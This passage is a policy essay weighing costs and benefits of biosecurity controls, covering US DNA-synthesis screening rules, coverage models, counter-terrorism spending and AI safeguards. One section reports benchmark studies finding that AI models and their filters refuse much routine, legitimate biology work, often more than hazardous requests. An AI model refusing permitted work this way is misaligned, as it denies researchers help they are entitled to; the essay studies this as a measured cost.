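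Nobody knows how many plots screening has stopped. There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, which could mean that screening deters people or that almost nobody has tried. Tests give better evidence. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Other experts disputed its methods, but IFP says that several unpublished studies support the general finding. The researchers kept those studies private to avoid revealing weaknesses, so outsiders can't judge how bad the problem is.

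### The US policy of November 2026

The US government first published guidance on screening in 2010, as a voluntary "best practice" (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The 2024 framework told recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen. But suppliers only had to declare that they screened, and later tests found that some screened badly.

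On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with a stricter policy, known as NSTM-6. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main rules:

| Subject | Rule under NSTM-6 |
|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient |
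| What they may buy | Synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines that make them, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers" |
| What suppliers must screen | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more, using approved software |
| Other duties of suppliers | Verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years |
| Penalties | Immediate loss of funding, and up to five years without access to federal money |

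The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will write the standards and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. It will also test the software and the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. This testing is probably the most important change, because a supplier's own declaration is weak evidence of how many dangerous orders the supplier would catch.

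The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. A new machine may run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, and it may work offline only under conditions that NIST has verified. Few laboratories have these machines yet, and IFP argues that building in controls now will be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later.

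The penalties give universities a strong reason to supervise their staff, because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government. The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027, so any effect on the risk will be smaller before then.

In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a news story in Science, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the US move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Esvelt, the biologist who wants to delay access to pandemic weapons, also welcomes the policy and expects it to make misuse harder. But he thinks some key terms are vague, and objects that it doesn't require screening of sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides. At least one existing program can screen sequences as short as 30 nucleotides with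 few false alarms, so a lower threshold looks feasible.

### Buyers without federal money

NSTM-6 doesn't apply to companies, private laboratories or individuals who receive no federal research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 per cent of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. That figure probably understates the gap, because a lone attacker is much less likely than a university scientist to have a federal grant.

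The policy could still affect private buyers indirectly. A supplier that has paid for approved software to serve universities may find it simpler to screen every customer, and Esvelt hopes that many will. NTI points out that nothing requires this, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Without that expense, they can charge less than competitors that screen.

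Two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, are meant to close the gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Senate bill in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. NTI wants Congress to combine the two into a law that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whoever the buyer is. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules, and NIST would test the software.

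NTI hopes Congress will pass the combined law early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when the current term ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A law would be harder to undo than NSTM-6, which a later president can revise.

Support for a law requiring screening is unusually broad. In June 2026 scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) calling for one. The signatories included the Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Large American suppliers also back legislation, partly because it would impose the same costs on their competitors. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules can favour big companies, which can comply more easily, and think clear public standards would help smaller suppliers.

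### Britain and the European Union

Britain has had voluntary guidance for suppliers and customers since October 2024, and the government made mandatory screening a priority in 2025. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every company selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU to screen its orders. The act would cover the private buyers that NSTM-6 leaves out. Member states would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

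National rules can also affect suppliers abroad. IFP describes a German supplier that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of synthetic DNA purchases, and that US rules for the whole market could reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. But plotters may not buy from the same companies as everyone else, so rules that cover half of all orders won't necessarily stop half of all plots.

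### What 80 per cent coverage achieves

Since some suppliers will probably never screen, the value of the whole system depends on whether a plotter can find them. Sentinel Bio has set four targets for 2030:

- More than 80 per cent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers.
- Plotters can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.
- Honest customers can still get DNA cheaply and without much trouble.
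- In realistic tests, 90 per cent of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences.

Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen, that they catch nine in ten dangerous orders, and that a plotter picks a supplier at random. The chance that one order gets through is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 per cent. If half of all blocked orders lead the plotter to give up or to an arrest, and the other half lead to a new order, then:

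Share of plotters who get through = p ÷ (p + r × (1 − p))

Here p is the chance that one order gets through, and r is the chance that a blocked order ends the attempt. With p at 0.28 and r at 0.5, 44 per cent of plotters eventually get the DNA and screening stops the other 56 per cent. But if they all know of a supplier that doesn't screen, it stops none of them:

| Suppliers that screen | Plotters stopped if suppliers look alike | Plotters stopped if they can find one that doesn't screen |
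|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 29% | 0% |
| 80% | 56% | 0% |
| 90% | 68% | 0% |
| 100% | 82% | 82% |

Real plotters would fall between the two columns. If half of them could find a supplier that doesn't screen, 80 per cent coverage would stop 28 per cent of them. In the base example, that would lower the ten-year risk from 18.1 to 13.4 per cent. If no plotter could tell which suppliers screen, the risk would fall to 8.4 per cent. These figures assume that every plot needs an order of synthetic DNA.

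Sentinel Bio and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande developed a more detailed model that also includes people deterred before they order anything. Raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent made little difference, but the benefit grew quickly once coverage passed 50 to 60 per cent. Deterrence can make the rise steeper. In the simple calculation, someone who gives up when the chance of being stopped reaches 50 per cent would be deterred once coverage reached about 74 per cent. Sentinel Bio describes its 80 per cent figure as a target and doesn't claim it is a threshold.

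Its case for uncertainty draws on LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets the police track a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. The comparison is too favourable to DNA screening. If 2 per cent of cars have transmitters, a thief who steals 100 cars has an 87 per cent chance of taking at least one that has a transmitter. A plotter may need only a few orders, so the same coverage would threaten them much less. This helps explain why LoJack could work at 2 per cent while Sentinel Bio wants 80 per cent for DNA.

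Sentinel Bio therefore opposes public lists of suppliers that screen, since a list would also show which ones don't. This is hard to reconcile with a policy like NSTM-6, because scientists with federal grants have to know which suppliers are certified, and a certified supplier will want to advertise. A law that covered every supplier in a country would avoid the problem, because plotters would have to assume that any supplier might screen, even if a few broke the law.

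Secrecy also keeps customers from identifying and avoiding careless suppliers. A regulator could use confidential tests to put pressure on those suppliers without revealing their names to plotters.

Coverage today is probably well below the target, though nobody has a reliable figure. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that the public can identify. Others may screen without saying so. The 700 appear to include many companies that sell only short pieces of DNA, a larger and more scattered market than the one for whole genes.

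Even for gene-length DNA, screening rules in a few places would not be enough. The United States has about 25 per cent of suppliers, China 33 per cent and the EU 11 per cent. If all three required screening and every supplier complied, 69 per cent of suppliers would screen, plus any elsewhere that already do. Rules in the United States and the EU alone would cover 36 per cent. China has no national requirement, although some of its largest suppliers, including BGI, belong to an international consortium whose members agree to screen.

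### Other routes and NIST's budget

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, worries that NSTM-6 concentrates on synthetic DNA and leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen. Those routes make screening less valuable, but not worthless. If 80 per cent of plots rely on synthetic DNA and screening stops 56 per cent of those, it stops 45 per cent of all plots, as long as nobody switches to another route. Sentinel Bio accepts that other routes matter and has started a programme on collections of live pathogens, contract laboratories and automated laboratories.

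Gronvall also notes that the rules for benchtop synthesisers apply only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange machines already in use, but doesn't require it. The number of uncontrolled machines should fall as they wear out, though that could take years. Sentinel Bio knows of nobody who works full-time on making benchtop machines secure.

Money for NIST may matter as much as the wording of the rules. The agency has a lot to do in less than a year, and its duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubts the money is assured. If a lack of testing meant that suppliers caught only 50 per cent of dangerous orders rather than 90 per cent, 80 per cent coverage would stop 25 per cent of plotters who can't tell suppliers apart, rather than 56 per cent. Esvelt also expects the policy to give biosafety officers at research institutions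 a lot of extra work.

Screening software also has to keep up with technology. AI-designed sequences have exposed weaknesses in it, which updates have reduced. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say screening could one day become less robust than they had hoped, in which case Sentinel Bio would give it lower priority. They still think better software and wider rules can make DNA much harder to misuse.

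Gronvall and Sentinel Bio agree that screening should be one layer among several. It may work well alongside controls on AI models because classifiers assess conversations, while suppliers know what DNA the customer wants and where to send it. If attackers using an open-weight substitute had a 4 per cent chance of success and screening stopped 56 per cent of them, their overall chance would fall to about 1.8 per cent. The reduction would be smaller if people skilled enough to run an open-weight model were also better at getting past suppliers.

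Neither model safeguards nor screening would help once a pathogen was spreading, so Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would be just as useful in a natural pandemic.

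## Comparing the benefit with the cost

A control can lower the risk of a catastrophe and still be a bad use of money. Under the break-even rule, it is worth having if

Cost per year < fall in annual risk × loss from one catastrophe

In the base example, the control lowers the annual risk from 2 to 1.1 per cent, after allowing for some blocked actors moving to another route. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, that reduction is worth $9 billion a year. If the base rate were 100 times lower, the same control would be worth $90 million a year, even though it would stop the same share of attempts.

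### When experts disagree about the base rate

Because estimates of the base rate differ so widely, it helps to ask how high the rate would have to be to justify the control:

Break-even base rate = cost per year ÷ (share of risk removed × loss)

A control that costs $500 million a year and removes 45 per cent of the risk of a $1 trillion loss breaks even at a base rate of 0.11 per cent a year, or one catastrophe every 900 years. Officials then only have to judge whether the true rate is higher or lower. Merrick and McLay recommend the same approach to deterrence. If the control removed half as much risk as expected, the break-even rate would only double, to 0.22 per cent.

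Credible estimates of the base rate sometimes fall on both sides of the break-even point. Officials should then use the average estimate, weighted by how likely each expert is to be right, because the benefit rises in proportion to the base rate. Suppose nine experts put the base rate at 0.02 per cent and a tenth puts it at 2 per cent. If all ten are equally likely to be right, the average is 0.22 per cent and the control is worth about $980 million a year, almost twice its cost, although officials using the median estimate would reject it. The control breaks even if the tenth expert has a 4.6 per cent chance of being right.

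The highest estimate therefore has the most influence and needs the closest scrutiny. Someone who expects a nuclear attack every fifty years should be able to say how many thefts, black-market deals and failed plots that rate implies, and whether investigators have found close to that many.

### Mueller and Stewart's case against counter-terrorism spending

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have applied the break-even test to American counter-terrorism and found that much of the spending fails. Their paper *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014) estimates that the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before September 2001. They assume that the extra money removed half of the risk, which they consider generous. Even then, the spending would be justified only if, without any security measures, the country would have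 faced 300 attacks a year like the Boston Marathon bombing, or three like those of September 2001 every four years. In the twelve years after 2001, Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States.

Mueller and Stewart think some imperfect controls can be worth their cost. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counter-terrorism. If that spending removed 90 per cent of the risk, it would pay for itself as long as an attack like those of September 2001 would otherwise happen at least once every 60 years. Stronger cockpit doors also appear to be worth the money. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's work, but seem to add almost no protection.

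The result is less clear for nuclear terrorism. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, calculated the net benefit of the same $75 billion for a range of losses and base rates, assuming that it removed 45 per cent of the risk:

| Yearly chance of a successful attack without the extra spending | Loss of $200 billion (September 2001) | Loss of $1 trillion (nuclear bomb in a port) | Loss of $5 trillion (nuclear bomb in Manhattan) |
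|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$74 billion | −$71 billion | −$53 billion |
| 5% | −$71 billion | −$53 billion | +$38 billion |
| 10% | −$66 billion | −$30 billion | +$150 billion |
| 25% | −$53 billion | +$38 billion | +$488 billion |

Bunn estimated the risk of nuclear terrorism at about 3.4 per cent a year. At that rate, and with a loss of $5 trillion, the spending would almost exactly break even if it removed 45 per cent of the nuclear risk. That is doubtful, because most of the money goes on protection against much smaller attacks. Mueller thinks nuclear terrorism is far less likely than Bunn estimated, in which case the benefit would fall far short of the cost.

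Critics could object that attacks have been rare because the spending worked. Mueller and Stewart reply that there were also few plots in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures were in place. They also doubt that the authorities have foiled many large plots in secret, since police forces usually publicise their successes. These points are good evidence about shootings and small bombs, but weaker evidence about a nuclear or biological plot, which could take years to prepare.

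### Extreme and irreversible losses

Mueller and Stewart defend multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss against the objection that this understates how bad a catastrophe would be. They argue that the method is sound but that people use the results poorly. They also argue that officials should be roughly neutral about risk, because money spent on a measure that saves few lives could save many more elsewhere.

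The strength of this objection depends on the size of the loss. Economists often assume that a dollar matters more to people who have less. Under one common version of this assumption, the dollar value of a loss that takes a fraction f of everyone's income should be multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − f) to reflect how bad it is. The multiplier is only about 1.03 for a loss of 3 per cent, so the simple calculation is accurate enough, but it is 2 for a loss of half of all income and 10 for a loss of 90 per cent. The objection is therefore strong for a pandemic that could end civilisation, but weak for most of the attacks in Mueller and Stewart's table.

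The dollar figure may also be too low because it leaves out how governments react. Mueller and Stewart exclude the wars that followed the September 2001 attacks from their estimate of the attacks' cost, although those in Iraq and Afghanistan cost $150 billion in 2009 alone.

There is also more reason to act early when a loss would be irreversible. A government can drop a control that proves unnecessary, but nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* likewise rejects waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. Irreversibility is a good reason to keep a control that imposes little burden while researchers gather evidence, but a weaker reason to keep a burdensome one, because some of the harm a control does, such as delaying a vaccine, is irreversible too.

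### How a large enough loss can justify anything

If the assumed loss is $1,000 trillion, a control that costs $9 billion a year pays for itself by cutting the annual probability of the catastrophe by one in 110,000. Nobody could measure so small a change, so almost any control would pass a cost-benefit test. Mueller and Stewart quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier's warning that worst-case thinking "can be used to support any position or its opposite". For example, someone could oppose a nuclear power station because it might melt down, or support it because the country might otherwise run out of power and collapse into anarchy.

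The Department of Homeland Security has made a related mistake. It often gave a target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, then added up to 20 points for the likelihood of one. A target that nobody would attack could therefore score 80 and outrank a less important target that someone was certain to attack. Multiplying by the likelihood would have given the first target a score of zero.

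One safeguard against this is to apply the same assumed loss to the control's side effects. If limits on virology delay vaccines and raise the risk of the same catastrophe by one in 110,000 a year, the added risk cancels the whole benefit in the example. Another safeguard is to compare controls with each other. Officials can choose between two controls against the same catastrophe without agreeing on the size of the loss, because it doesn't affect which control removes more risk per dollar.

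### Costs that a budget leaves out

The burden of a control often falls on people outside the agency that runs it. Mueller and Stewart put the direct cost of the extra American security at $85 billion in 2009, including private spending, and its indirect costs at another $47 billion. Airport queues alone cost passengers about $10 billion. The queues also led some people to drive instead of flying, and one study estimated that this caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year. By comparison, Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones in the years after 2001.

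For banks, much of the cost of controls on terrorist financing is the time staff spend checking alerts. The bank in the earlier example had 10,000 false alarms a year and found nine payments for a plot. If each alert takes two hours to check and staff cost $50 an hour, the bank spends about $1 million a year, or $111,000 for each of the nine payments. The calculation should include only the extra cost of looking for terrorists. A bank's total compliance budget would overstate that cost, because many of the same checks are also meant to catch money launderers.

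Privacy has no market price, but officials can work out how much it would have to be worth to change the decision. Suppose the control in the base example costs $2 billion and involves reading the messages of 100 million people. That leaves $7 billion of annual benefit, or $70 per person. If people would need more than $70 a year on average to accept the monitoring, the control isn't worth having.

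A control can also make people too confident. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that checking DNA orders against lists of known dangers may miss new sequences designed by AI. The main US list had only 63 regulated pathogens and toxins. In the base example, if officials relaxed other defences because they trusted the control, and this doubled an attacker's chance of success on both routes, the annual risk would be 2.2 per cent, compared with 2 per cent with no control.

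Money spent on prevention also can't be spent on vaccines, detection or hospitals. Suppose a vaccine programme would halve the loss from a catastrophe. With a base rate of 2 per cent and a loss of $1 trillion, it would save an average of $10 billion a year, slightly more than the control saves. Together they would save $14.5 billion, less than the $19 billion sum of their separate savings, because each reduces the loss left for the other to prevent. The programme might also discourage attacks. A RAND report counts public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, according to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026).

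### False alarms when the threat is rare

Port inspectors face the same problem as the bank. Merrick and McLay cite figures from an earlier study in which radiation monitors checking 10 billion containers would detect four real threats and raise about 250 million false alarms. Most of the false alarms come from harmless goods that give off a little radiation, such as ceramic tiles. A second monitor of the same kind barely helps, because the tiles usually set that off too.

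Suppose an AI company has a million users who ask about biology, and one of them each year is a plotter with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The company's classifier flags 95 per cent of plotters and 1 per cent of honest users. It therefore flags about 10,000 honest users a year, and only about one in 10,500 of the people it flags is a plotter.

The control could still be worth having. If a block ends the plot, the control prevents an average loss of $9.5 billion a year. The false alarms cost $200 million a year if each honest user who is blocked loses work worth $20,000. But if there is only one plotter every hundred years, the benefit falls to $95 million a year and the control costs more than it saves.

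A second check that uses different evidence can change that result. Suppose a reviewer spends $100 checking each flagged user's institution, clears 95 per cent of the honest users and wrongly clears one plotter in ten. The total cost falls to about $11 million, while the benefit falls only to about $86 million, so the control is worthwhile even at the lower base rate.

### How often AI models refuse legitimate biology

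Researchers have begun to measure how much honest work AI safeguards block. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. It tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, which refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones.

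The companies' filters caused most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, they blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4 per cent. The filters seemed to react to words such as "pathogen", so they could block ordinary research and still miss a danger hidden in an attached file. Some refusals of routine tasks were reasonable, because the research could also have harmful uses.

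*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) found that most of 52 models answered more than 98 per cent of 144 harmless biology questions. The two most restrictive, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered 76 and 79 per cent. Many of these questions were simpler and more general than Wintermute and colleagues' tasks, which probably explains why models refused fewer of them. If so, refusals affect working biologists much more than students. Patrick Boyle, one of Wintermute's co-authors, said in effect that using AI for bioengineering is a daily "experience of frustration", though companies like his have a commercial interest in looser safeguards.

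Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found in *RefusalBench* that 19 leading models refused between 0.1 and 94.6 per cent of the same biology prompts, and that the strictest models weren't reliably better at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones. Safeguards can improve without blocking much more legitimate work. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on Marshall and colleagues' dangerous prompts rose from 46 to 74 per cent, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.

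How much a user loses from a refusal depends on what they would otherwise have had. Fable 5 passes blocked biology questions to a weaker model, so the user loses only the difference between the two models. Anthropic says that developing more precise safeguards before launch would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Blocking almost all biology questions at first may therefore have harmed users less than a delay would have.

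Lost time is probably the smaller part of the cost to science. If 100,000 biologists each lose ten hours a year to refusals, at $50 an hour, the total is $50 million a year. But if a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year and refusals delay it by a month, about 83 more people die. At $7 million per life, a common American figure that Mueller and Stewart cite, the loss is about $580 million. Nobody has measured how often refusals cause such delays, so the cost of those delays could be the largest cost of the safeguards or close to zero.

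### Keep, strengthen, move or drop

Once officials have estimated the costs and the break-even base rate, they can choose what to do:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The benefit exceeds the cost at every credible base rate, and no other use of the money would reduce the risk more | Keep the control |
| A stronger version would remove enough extra risk to cover its extra cost | Strengthen it |
| Attackers can easily replace what the control blocks, but also need something scarcer | Move it to the scarcer input |
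| The cost exceeds the benefit even at the highest credible base rate | Drop it |
| The answer depends on which credible base rate is right | Keep a cheap version for a fixed period and gather evidence |

A decision to strengthen a control should compare the added benefit with the added cost. Suppose the control in the base example costs $2 billion a year, and another $4 billion would raise its interception rate from 60 to 80 per cent. The improvement would add only $3 billion of benefit, so officials should keep the control as it is, even though the stronger control's total benefit of $12 billion would be twice its total cost of $6 billion.

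Developers can also move a control that gets in the way of useful work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the company trained that biology model not to refuse sophisticated questions and relies mainly on vetting its users. An attacker then needs a credible institution, which is scarce, rather than a cleverly worded request. For physical weapons, the scarce input may be nuclear material or synthetic DNA.

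After the decision, someone should keep measuring the risk the control removes and the legitimate work it blocks. AI safeguards can change within weeks. When Marshall and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 again in July, its refusal rate for dangerous prompts had fallen from 67 to 52 per cent. Average scores can also hide gaps, since most of the 52 models tested answered every question on one dangerous subject. A developer should repeat its tests after each update and check the results by subject.

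### Agreeing in advance what would change the decision

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) wants governments to decide in advance what evidence should lead to action. He recalls that in 2023, after a strain of bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president. Officials had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found no unexpected rise, and didn't alert the president.

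In October 2026 Panjabi proposed three similar triggers for AI, each with a response:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert | Independent experts test models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers add watermarks and tracing to biological design tools |
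| AI substantially reduces the practical experience needed for dangerous biological work | Governments expand screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers |

Acting on these triggers is better than waiting for an attack, but some of the responses would come too late. A DNA supplier may not be able to tell that AI designed a sequence unless the design tool already adds a watermark, so tracing has to be in place before the trigger. Independent testing is also one of the best ways to find out whether novices can solve expert problems. Governments should introduce tracing and independent testing now and reserve the triggers for more expensive measures.

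The triggers also need numerical thresholds, because "substantially" could mean a gain of five percentage points in a laboratory trial or fifty, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to choose the higher figure. Officials could use the break-even rule to calculate how large a gain would make the next safeguard worth its cost, and set the threshold there. They should also agree on what evidence would justify loosening a control, such as an equally capable open-weight model or a trial that finds little uplift, because otherwise restrictions will only accumulate.
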